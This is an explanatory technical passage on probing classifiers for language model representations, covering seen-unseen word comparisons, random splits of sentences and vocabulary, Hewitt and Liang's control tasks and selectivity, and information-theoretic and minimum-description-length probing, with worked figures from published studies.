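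Tagging experiments from the 1990s suggest that rare words can be easier. In *Unsupervised Learning of Word-Category Guessing Rules*, a text of 5,970 words contained 347 that were missing from the tagger's lexicon. With those words in the lexicon, the tagger got 98.5% of them right. A much smaller lexicon was missing 2,215 words, which must have included many more common ones. With these in the lexicon, the same tagger got only 90.3% of them right. Every word was in the lexicon in both cases, so the 8-point difference came from which words were in each group.

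The same experiment also gives a fairer measure of what the lexicon contributed. Before the 347 words were added, the tagger guessed their tags correctly for 81.8% of them. Afterwards, it was right for 98.5%. This gain of 16.7 points is measured on identical words, so neither rarity nor the mix of labels can explain it. Both could contribute to the raw seen-unseen gap, which compares different words.

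For this reason, Rosa, Musil and Mareček call the raw comparison "inadequate and uninformative" and instead sample comparable groups of seen and unseen words. They also doubt that a probe can avoid memorising very common words, because the language model probably treats many of them as special cases.

Very large gaps can still be informative. In part-of-speech tagging, the accuracy of Ray Choudhury and Kalra's untrained encoder dropped by 42 points on unseen words, which a mix of labels is unlikely to explain. A probe that recognised no words and always guessed "noun" would probably do better on unseen words than on seen ones. But the gaps that Rosa, Musil and Mareček found with contextual vectors were all below 5 points, and in the invented example the mix of labels produced a 4-point gap without any memorising.

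## How can seen and unseen words be made comparable?

A gap of a few points in accuracy between seen and unseen words means little if the unseen words are rarer or have harder labels. One remedy is to choose at random which words the probe sees in training. Rosa, Musil and Mareček do this by dividing the training sentences at random, while other researchers divide the vocabulary. Dividing the vocabulary keeps common words in the test, which dividing the sentences does not, but it means the probe trains on sentences that contain the words later tested as unseen.

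### Dividing the sentences

The procedure of Rosa, Musil and Mareček has six steps:

1. Divide the training sentences at random into two equal piles, a seen pile and an unseen pile.
2. Train the probe on the seen pile only.
3. Run the probe on the usual test set.
4. Count a word as seen if it occurs in the seen pile and nowhere in the unseen pile.
5. Count a word as unseen if it occurs in the unseen pile and nowhere in the seen pile.
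6. Compute the probe's accuracy on the test tokens of each group, and ignore all other test tokens.

Suppose "saunter" occurs in two training sentences. If both sentences are in the same pile, the word counts as seen or unseen according to that pile. If they are in different piles, the researcher excludes the word from that round. The researcher also excludes words from any labelled sentences used to tune the probe, then repeats the whole procedure with new random piles and pools the results.

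Step 4 makes the two groups comparable. In a raw comparison, every word in the probe's training data counts as seen, including "the". With step 4, each seen word was equally likely to be an unseen word, because swapping the two piles would swap the two groups. On average, the groups therefore have the same mix of parts of speech, the same frequency in the language model's own training text and the same share of ambiguous words. If the probe still does better on the seen group by more than chance would produce, the likely reason is that it trained on those words.

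A single division can still produce unbalanced groups of seen and unseen words, especially when few words qualify. Repeating the division evens this out because the same word moves between the groups. In ten repetitions, a word found in one training sentence will land in each group about five times, so the probe's accuracy on that word when seen can be compared with its accuracy when unseen.

### Which words get a score

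Suppose there are N training sentences and a word occurs in n of them. The first of those n sentences lands in the seen pile with probability 1/2. Once it has, N/2 − 1 of the N − 1 remaining places are in the seen pile, so the second sentence joins it with a probability slightly below 1/2, and so on. The chance that all n land in the seen pile is:

(N/2)/N × (N/2 − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N/2 − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) ≈ (1/2)ⁿ

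The chance that all n land in the unseen pile is the same.

| Training sentences with the word | Chance of being a seen word | Chance of being an unseen word | Chance of being ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 511/512 |

The approximation works when n is small compared with N. With only 100 training sentences, the exact chance for a word found in 10 of them is about 1 in 1,685. A word found in more than half of the sentences cannot fit into one pile, so its chance is zero.

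Repeating the procedure helps with fairly rare words but not with common ones. Over ten repetitions, a word found in three sentences has a 53% chance of appearing in both groups at least once, but a word found in ten sentences has only a 2% chance of receiving any score. Some words are also too rare to appear in the test set.

This procedure therefore measures the gap for uncommon words. That gap cannot be used in the coverage formula to find how much of a probe's overall accuracy depends on memory, because the procedure ignores the words that make up most test tokens.

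Rosa, Musil and Mareček accept losing the function words, since training sentences chosen to avoid "the" would hardly represent English, but they consider the loss of common nouns and verbs a shortcoming. They defend the focus on rarer words by arguing that a network most needs a general feature like "noun" for rare words, so a probe should find the feature there if it exists.

But a probe has the least opportunity to memorise rare words, so the accuracy gap on them can be small even if the probe has memorised many common ones.

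The set of scored words also changes with the amount of training data. A word that occurs in 1% of sentences will occur about once in 100 training sentences, and the procedure can easily score it. In 10,000 sentences, it will occur about 100 times and will almost never get a score. Gaps measured with different amounts of training data therefore cover different words, and the scored words become rarer as the data grows.

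### The gap in a Czech–English translation system

Rosa, Musil and Mareček tried the procedure on a transformer they had trained to translate Czech into English. Its vocabulary was the 25,000 most frequent words in its training text, and it did not split words into subwords. They probed for part of speech in both the system's static input embeddings and the contextual outputs of its encoder, the part that processes the Czech sentence. The labels came from a large Czech treebank.

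The experiments used linear probes and MLP probes with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on 50 to 30,000 sentences. Each experiment was repeated ten times, and the tables give accuracy in per cent ± the standard deviation over the repetitions. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded accuracies.

Linear probe:

| Training sentences | Static, seen | Static, unseen | Gap | Contextual, seen | Contextual, unseen | Gap |
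|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 ± 0.9 | 74.3 ± 7.6 | 24.1 | 90.5 ± 3.4 | 87.3 ± 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 78.0 ± 2.3 | 19.0 | 89.1 ± 1.8 | 86.8 ± 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 97.6 ± 0.7 | 80.5 ± 3.2 | 17.1 | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 82.8 ± 1.5 | 14.2 | 94.7 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 1.7 | 11.4 | 95.5 ± 0.5 | 94.9 ± 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 95.2 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 10.0 | 95.7 ± 0.8 | 95.5 ± 0.8 | 0.2 |
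| 30,000 | 93.5 ± 0.6 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 5.4 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 95.9 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |

MLP probe:

| Training sentences | Static, seen | Static, unseen | Gap | Contextual, seen | Contextual, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 ± 0.9 | 76.6 ± 6.9 | 21.8 | 97.7 ± 1.5 | 93.3 ± 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 97.0 ± 0.7 | 81.4 ± 3.0 | 15.6 | 96.2 ± 1.0 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 87.4 ± 1.9 | 10.3 | 97.2 ± 0.3 | 94.5 ± 0.9 | 2.7 |
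| 1,000 | 97.7 ± 0.5 | 89.8 ± 1.4 | 7.9 | 96.8 ± 0.7 | 94.9 ± 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 1.0 | 5.6 | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 98.7 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 1.0 | 5.2 | 98.0 ± 0.7 | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 94.2 ± 1.2 | 4.1 | 97.7 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 0.7 | 1.6 |

As the training data grew, the linear probe's accuracy gap between seen and unseen words fell from 24.1 points to 5.4 with static embeddings, and from 3.3 points to zero with contextual ones. The MLP probe's gap on contextual embeddings fell from 4.4 points to 1.6.

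Some of the small gaps could be due to chance. At 50 sentences, the linear probe's gap on contextual vectors is 3.3 points, but the two accuracies varied by 3.4 and 5.6 points between repetitions. If we treat the two accuracies and the ten repetitions as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 5.6²)/√10 ≈ 2.1 points, so the gap is not clearly different from zero. The 0.2-point gap at 10,000 sentences could also easily be due to chance. The MLP probe's 1.6-point gap at 30,000 sentences, however, is more than five times its standard error of about 0.3. These standard errors are rough because the repetitions reuse the same sentences.

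A larger gap between seen and unseen accuracy did not mean worse generalisation. With 50 training sentences, the MLP probe had a larger gap than the linear probe on contextual vectors, but it was correct on 93.3% of unseen tokens, compared with 87.3% for the linear probe. It was also more accurate on unseen words at every other training size, though by only 0.2 points at the largest.

Rosa, Musil and Mareček do not say how they treated treebank words outside the system's 25,000-word vocabulary. Translation systems that use whole words usually replace all such words with one "unknown" symbol, which would give them all the same static vector. A probe must give the same label to all words that share a static vector, whether or not the words appeared in its training data. This could matter a great deal, because most of the scored words are rare.

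The results suggest that the scores include few words unknown to the translation system. With 30,000 training sentences, the MLP probe correctly labelled 98.4% of seen tokens from static vectors alone. Unknown words share a vector, so if half of them had the most common part of speech, the probe would have mislabelled the other half. At that rate, no more than about 3% of the scored seen tokens could have been unknown words. The published gaps must therefore come almost entirely from words that the translation system knew.

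The procedure also counts each inflected form as a separate word. The Czech noun "hrad" ("castle") has forms such as "hradu", "hradem" and "hrady". If the system gives them similar vectors, a probe trained on "hradu" can label "hradem" correctly without learning any feature shared by nouns in general. This would raise accuracy on unseen words and make the gap between seen and unseen words too small.

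### Dividing the vocabulary

Levy and colleagues divided the vocabulary into training and test words to prevent lexical memorisation, and lost about half their word pairs. This is the expected loss if each word has a 1/2 chance of landing in either set. Both words of a pair then land in training a quarter of the time and in test a quarter of the time. The remaining half of the pairs have one word in each set, so the researcher has to discard them.

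Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) extended this concern to BERT in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. They trained an MLP probe to judge whether one word names a category that includes the other, as "bird" includes "robin". The nine categories included birds, fish, vehicles and tools. In one setting, the training data contained the category names but not the test words paired with them. In the other, it contained neither.

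*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy above 90% when one of the two words was familiar and below 60% when neither was. Guessing would give 50%. In the easier setting, the probe cannot have stored the answer for "robin", because "robin" was new. But it could learn from other birds what the vectors of bird names look like, and match new ones to "bird", without any general notion of a category. In the harder setting, it had to extend the pattern to new categories after training on only a few. The low score may therefore reflect the small number of examples as well as the lack of a general pattern in BERT's vectors.

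Cao and colleagues divide the vocabulary by lemma, or dictionary form, so "hradu" and "hradem" fall on the same side of the split. They probe for six relations between nouns, such as part and whole or opposites. If "body" and "leg" form a training pair, no test pair can contain "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". They use cross-validation, in which each portion of the lemmas is used once for testing. This wastes less data than an even split, because fewer pairs have one word on each side and must be discarded. With a fifth of the lemmas in the test portion, for instance, a random pair has a 32% chance of being split this way, compared with 50% for halves.

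When each label applies to a single word, splitting the vocabulary creates no pairs with one word on each side, so there are none to discard. Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, split the vocabulary in a study of recurrent networks that translated French into Italian, German and English. They probed for the number and gender of nouns and adjectives and for the tense of verbs, and left out words that were ambiguous for the feature being probed.

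They first showed why the division was necessary. They gave a meaningless yes-or-no label to a random half of the vocabulary and trained classifiers to predict it from static embeddings, with the same words in training and test. A linear classifier was right 86% of the time and a non-linear one 98%. The linear classifier had only 1,000 numbers per word to fit labels for up to 30,000 words. It probably did so well because accuracy was measured over tokens, most of which come from a modest number of common words.

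Bisazza and Tump then split the 30,000 word types at random into two sets of 15,000. They trained each classifier only on tokens of words in the first set and tested it on tokens of words in the second. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the results.

After the split, static embeddings did no better on any of the three features than always guessing the most common label, even for frequent words. The networks' recurrent states, which are contextual, did clearly better. Their accuracy on gender averaged 68% and rose to 77% when a single network translated into all three languages.

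These static embeddings look much worse than the Czech ones, from which a linear probe tagged up to 88% of unseen tokens correctly, but the labels differ. A network's input embeddings can separate nouns from verbs without separating masculine nouns from feminine ones.

The main advantage of a vocabulary split is that a word's frequency does not affect its chance of being held out. A noun found in 1,000 sentences has the same 1/2 chance as one found in a single sentence. The split therefore covers the common nouns and verbs that Rosa, Musil and Mareček could not score. Bisazza and Tump report accuracy only on held-out words, which shows how well the classifier generalises but not how much it memorises. Also scoring the test tokens of the other 15,000 words would give a seen-unseen gap between comparable groups.

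### Separate target words in 42 languages

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) uses 247 tasks, each concerning one feature of one part of speech in one language, such as the tense of English verbs. Each task has 2,000 sentences for training, 200 for tuning and 200 for testing. Each sentence has one labelled target word, and no word form is a target in more than one of the three sets.

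Ács (2025), in *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models*, describes a sampling method that draws ten training sentences, then one for tuning and one for testing, and repeats this until the sets are full. This avoids using up the common words in training and leaving only rare ones for the test. The average task has 190 different target words in its 200 test sentences, so a few common words cannot dominate the score.

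Ács and colleagues trained small MLP probes on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Average accuracy was 90.4% for mBERT and 91.8% for XLM-RoBERTa, compared with 41.0% for always choosing the most common label. No word was a target in both training and testing, so the probes cannot have reached these scores by storing labels for whole target words.

However, probes on fully untrained versions of the two models still scored 67.0% and 70.1%. Ács and colleagues attribute this to word identity, but the target words do not repeat, so the probes must have relied on something else, most likely the ends of words. In 98% of tasks, the probes used the vector of the target's last subword, and multilingual BERT's tokenizer split the average target into about three pieces. A piece like "ed" can occur in hundreds of different verbs, so a probe can store a label for it even if the vectors are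 random and the training and test sets share no whole words.

Another of their baselines supports this explanation. A small network that processed sentences letter by letter, trained only on the 2,000 labelled sentences, scored 85.0%. New words in these tasks are often easy to label from their spelling, so 85.0% is a more demanding comparison than 41.0% for multilingual BERT's 90.4%.

A probe can also use information from the rest of the sentence. When Ács and colleagues replaced the target with a mask symbol in both training and test, the probes still scored 75.8% on multilingual BERT and 80.0% on XLM-RoBERTa. The sampling does not control the surrounding words. As Ács notes, if "read" is a target in training, it cannot be a target in the test set, but it can still occur elsewhere in a test sentence.

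Other studies separate training and test data by different units. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) splits treebank data by lemma for probes on the same two models. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) studies phrases that combine a verb with a noun, and splits its data by whole phrase. It uses 21 phrases for training and 7 for testing, and repeats the experiment with other random choices of 7. The repetition is important because a single unusual phrase can change the result when the test set is so small.

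### Held-out words in the training sentences

A vocabulary split removes the vectors of held-out words from the probe's training data, but the words themselves remain in the sentences. In "La pomme est petite" ("The apple is small"), for example, "petite" might be in the training half and "pomme" held out. The probe then trains on the vector for "petite", with the label "feminine". The network computed that vector after processing "pomme", so the vector may contain information about "pomme". If the probe learns to associate that information with "feminine", it has learned something about a word that is supposed to be unseen.

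Rosa, Musil and Mareček raise this problem as a reason for caution about Bisazza and Tump's approach. Their own procedure avoids it because the seen set contains no unseen words. For the same reason, it cannot score common words, which appear in almost any set of sentences.

Word vectors contain some information about neighbouring words. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) tested this with five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". It trained MLP probes on the vectors of one word to predict a property of another, such as whether the subject was singular or plural. In BERT, the probes could predict the subject's number and whether it was animate from the vector of any word in the sentence. From the other words' vectors, they predicted its gender correctly about 75% of the time. GPT processes text from left to right, so among the other words, only those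 after the subject had vectors containing information about it.

Klafka and Ettinger also tested whether probes could identify the subject noun itself, which is closer to what memorising requires. The probes had to choose from 30 candidates using BERT's vectors for other words in the sentence. Their accuracy was far above the 3% expected from guessing, but well below 100%. These vectors therefore carry a neighbour's general features more reliably than its identity, which should limit how much a probe can learn from them about a particular held-out word.

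In more recent models, the vectors of other words also carry information about a target word's meaning. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) describes tests of how much they carry in large language models. When the researchers fed each word to the model on its own, the other words' vectors gave only chance accuracy, so any information about the target must have come from processing the words together.

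Whether the traces help a probe probably depends on the label. Neighbouring words often agree in gender and number, as "petite" and "pomme" do, so the label the probe learns from the neighbour is also correct for the held-out word. But neighbours usually differ in part of speech. In "a long walk", a probe that associated traces of "walk" with the label of "long" would learn that "walk" is an adjective. The leak could therefore inflate accuracy on unseen words in a study of gender and slightly reduce it in a study of parts of speech. None of these studies measured the effect in points of accuracy.

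Pairs of words raise a similar problem. If both words come from the same sentence, each vector may contain information about the other word, which a probe could use as a sign that the two are related. Cao and colleagues therefore exclude all pairs that occur together in a sentence. Held-out words can still appear as context in the sentences that supply the training vectors.

Dropping every training sentence that contains a held-out word is unworkable with an even split of the word types, because very few sentences would remain. "They walk home after a long walk" has six word types, and the chance that all six fall in the training half is 1 in 64. For a sentence with 20 different words, the chance is about 1 in a million.

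Holding out fewer words makes the fix practical. If the researcher holds out a random 1% of word types, about 82% of sentences with 20 different words contain none of them. Rosa, Musil and Mareček describe a related design by Conneau and colleagues, who tested whether a sentence's vector reveals which words the sentence contains. They chose 1,000 words of medium frequency and used only sentences with exactly one of them. If a researcher divides those words between training and test, no training sentence will contain a test word. Applied to part-of-speech probing, this design would cover more common words than dividing the sentences does, but it would still leave out function words and work only with selected sentences.

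| Design | Chance that a word is held out | Held-out words in training sentences? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison of seen and unseen words | High for rare words, almost none for common ones | No | The two groups differ in frequency and labels |
| Random halves of the sentences | About (1/2)ⁿ for a word in n sentences | No | Common words get no score |
| Random halves of the vocabulary | 1/2 at any frequency | Yes | Traces of held-out words in training vectors |
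| Separate target words | Set by the sampling | Yes | Word endings and surrounding words still repeat |
| Separate lemmas for pairs of words | Set by the size of the test portion | Yes | Loss of pairs with one word on each side |
| Chosen words, one per sentence | Set by the researcher | No | Covers only the chosen words and sentences |

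## What do random-label control tasks add?

Unlike a split of the sentences or the vocabulary, a control task keeps the same words and changes their labels. Hewitt and Liang give every word type one random tag, then train the same kind of probe to predict these tags from the same vectors. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word, and its accuracy shows how well it can memorise. The method doesn't depend on held-out words, so it can cover even common words such as "the".

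### A task that only memory can solve

In "They walk home after a long walk", a control task might make "long" a pronoun, "home" a verb and "walk" a determiner, both times it appears here and in every other sentence of the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang draw the random tags in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text, so the mix of labels is about the same as in real text.

Even a probe that has memorised the tag of every seen word can only guess the tags of unseen ones. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore coverage (the share of test tokens whose words appeared in training) plus chance accuracy on the remaining tokens. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, where coverage is about 97.1%. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports that always guessing the most common tag is right for 12.6% of tokens in OntoNotes, another English corpus.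 If chance accuracy is similar on the Penn Treebank, the ceiling is 97.1 + 2.9 × 0.126 ≈ 97.5%.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a recurrent language model. ELMo has two contextual layers above its static word vectors. On the first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Replacing the linear probe with the MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones.

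Even the linear probe can memorise many of the random tags. If coverage was similar on the development sentences used for testing, the linear probe recalled the tag for about 73% of seen tokens and the MLP probe for about 95%.

### Why the ranking of layers can reverse

Hewitt and Liang also compared the two contextual layers with an untrained contextualiser, a recurrent network with random weights that runs on ELMo's trained word vectors. In this table, the control accuracies for the untrained contextualiser and the second layer are the accuracy on the real task minus the published selectivity.

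| Vectors | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | MLP, real | MLP, control | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained contextualiser | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Accuracy is higher on the first layer, but selectivity is higher on the second. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 points on random ones, so its selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Accuracy on real tags hardly varies between the rows, so their ranking by selectivity depends almost entirely on control accuracy.

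Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so the first layer's small lead could come from identity rather than from a better representation of nouns and verbs. The control task doesn't test this directly, because it shows only that the probe could have used identity more easily in that layer. Comparing the layers on unseen words would be a better test, because the first layer's lead should shrink or disappear there if it comes from word identity.

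Random tags are much easier to memorise from the untrained contextualiser than from ELMo's second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the second layer must depend more on features that ELMo learned. Accuracy on real tags alone could make training the second layer look useless, because a linear probe is within 0.3 points as accurate on the untrained contextualiser and an MLP probe is slightly more accurate on it.

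Untrained vectors can be harder to memorise from than trained ones. Li and colleagues gave each word a random tag and probed GPT-2 before and after randomising all its weights, including its word vectors. Accuracy on the random tags, or control accuracy, fell from 48.8% to 35.8% with a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% with an MLP. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so researchers comparing the selectivity of two probes should use the same vectors for both.

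Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a short prefix to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe, which suggests that the prefix method is the worst of the three at avoiding memorisation. Judged by accuracy on randomised GPT-2, though, the prefix method learns the least by itself. It scored 13.1% on real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.8% and the MLP 47.9%.

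### What a probe could memorise and what it did

Control accuracy, which is used to calculate selectivity, measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to learn the labels. The seen-unseen gap measures how much more accurate the probe is on real labels for words it saw in training than for words it didn't. If the two groups of words are comparable, the gap shows how much the probe gained from memorising.

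Control tasks and seen/unseen comparisons can disagree about an MLP probe on contextual vectors. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe came within about 5 points of the ceiling on random tags, so its selectivity was low and it could have memorised nearly every word. Rosa, Musil and Mareček found a gap of only 1.6 points between seen and unseen words for such a probe with 30,000 training sentences. The two studies used different models and languages, and the 1.6-point gap covers only uncommon words. Still, the results are compatible, because a probe that can memorise 95% of seen tokens may rely little on memorisation if the vectors already separate nouns from verbs.

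High selectivity does not rule out memorisation. A linear probe with a selectivity of 26 points can still recall about 73% of random tags. On the real task, it may only need to memorise the words that don't fit the general pattern, which could be few enough for it to do so.

Low selectivity can also result from the task. Li and Subramani found that selectivity stayed close to zero when probes predicted a word's lexeme, even in early layers where accuracy was high, and concluded that surface correlations explain most of this accuracy. But a word form nearly always has the same lexeme, just as it always has the same random label. Both tasks require identifying the word, so we would expect similar scores even from vectors that identify every word perfectly. When probes predicted inflection, such as plural or past tense, many words shared each label, and selectivity was 40 to 60 points.

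Selectivity can even be negative. In Hewitt and Liang's second real task, the probe picks the word in the sentence to which a given word attaches grammatically. In the control version, each word type gets one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. An MLP probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The real task depends on the sentence, while the control needs only word identity and position. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 according to the results table. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which is the table's figure for a bilinear probe trained with dropout, a method that randomly blanks out inputs.)

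*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still uses selectivity to track what Pythia models learn during training, and reports negative values for two tasks that depend on sentence structure. For some tasks about the frequency of word sequences, selectivity exceeded 1, although a perfect score on the real task is 1. The training and test sequences in those tasks did not overlap, so memorised labels could not help the control probe, which scored below zero on R², a measure of fit that is negative when predictions are worse than the average. Subtracting that negative score raised selectivity above the score on the real task.

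When the training and test words don't overlap, the ceiling on control-task accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity adds little to the ordinary score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, gives this reason for leaving out control tasks and also argues that separate words make memorising structurally impossible. That holds for whole words, but the untrained encoders of Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues did far better than chance on new words, probably by memorising word endings. A control task for this kind of memorising would need to assign random labels to subwords.

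Researchers can assign random labels to any unit that a probe might memorise. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by identifying only a state's position. One of the study's control tasks therefore gives each position a fixed random label.

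### Random labels change what there is to learn

Rosa, Musil and Mareček object that a control task changes the data whose memorisation it is meant to measure. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when the data has them. Random tags have no pattern beyond the word, so a probe's behaviour on them may be weak evidence of how it behaves on real tags. Rosa et al. therefore keep the real labels in their own method.

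An experiment in Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) supports the objection. They trained MLP probes on ELMo, starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and used a method that removes unnecessary units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The same initial architecture was therefore reduced to a much smaller probe when the labels followed a pattern.

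Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as context for a probe's accuracy, not as an estimate of how many real labels the probe memorised. A researcher who reads it that way can accept the objection to control tasks and still learn from a control accuracy of 93% that the probe's design did not prevent memorising.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise the related problem that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one random tag. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unseen words. The real task is harder in that it includes ambiguous words, and this lowers selectivity for a reason unrelated to memorising.

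### Should researchers restrict the probe?

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that combine high accuracy with high selectivity, which in practice means linear or small ones. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite, the most accurate probe available. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the vector R, meaning how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the tag:

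I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data, called its cross-entropy, estimates it from above:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + the probe's own error

The error is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe tightens this bound, and restricting the probe only loosens it. On this view, a probe can only learn what is predictable from the vectors, so it makes no sense to ask whether the vectors encode the structure or the probe learned the task.

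Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people memorise words when they learn a language. They dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's arguments for simple probes as well. The MLP probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a distinction that ELMo does not make. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP was more accurate overall, so relying on the simpler probe would lead to more misreadings.

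Pimentel and colleagues use a control that changes the vectors rather than the labels. They replace each contextual vector with a static one for the same word and measure how much information the context added. For English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. A probe given only the word's identity reduced it to 0.64 bits, and a probe on multilingual BERT reduced it to 0.23. Compared with fastText, whose static embeddings also use word parts, BERT added information in only five of eleven languages, and at most 8.8%. In Turkish, the estimate was 4.2% lower for BERT than for fastText. In theory this cannot happen, because a contextual vector that identifies the word contains everything the static one does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from limited training data.

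Mutual information cannot show whether a probe memorises, because word identity alone accounts for 2.97 of the 3.61 bits. Vectors that encoded only word identity would still score highly. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, if every contextual vector is unique, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract this information, but they leave open how to measure that.

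Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same equations. Cross-entropy can be low because the vectors contain more information or because the probe's own error is smaller, so the vectors and the probe contribute separately. Their further argument, that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe, is weaker because it assumes that random labels are independent of the vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, however, each label depends on the word, and the vectors identify the word well enough for a probe to predict 92.8% of the labels. The rank correlations between the two criteria were also only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings.

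Several of the same researchers soon took a middle position in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), arguing that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough by itself. Choosing the most accurate probe turns probing into ordinary tagging, while choosing the simplest makes a plain code for each word look better than BERT. They therefore plot accuracy against complexity and compare whole curves. Even then, fastText often matched or beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging. In English, BERT had a clear advantage only when the probe had to recover the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, so they recommended harder tasks.

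### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov offer one way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels using log₂ K bits for each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label in that block takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

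The total is the description length under this scheme, which Voita and Titov call the online code. If the probe finds a general pattern early, Alice needs fewer bits to send all later blocks. If it has to learn each word separately, she has to send more bits for more of the blocks. A second scheme, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels, and gave similar results.

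Using Hewitt and Liang's data and an MLP probe with two hidden layers, they obtained these test results:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

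On the static vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. "Walk" has the same static vector as a noun and as a verb, so the probe must get one of them wrong, whereas its random tag never changes. Pimentel and colleagues described this ambiguity problem. The random task was still harder to learn as measured by description length. Description length also ranked the first contextual layer above the second on real tags, the reverse of the ranking by selectivity.

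The early blocks also test generalisation to some extent. The first 0.1% of this dataset is only about 950 tokens, so the next block must contain many unseen words. But the total code length combines seen and unseen words, and a probe can still save bits in later blocks by recalling common words. According to *Pareto Probing*, another weakness of the variational code is that its result depends on which weights the researcher assumes to be likely before training.

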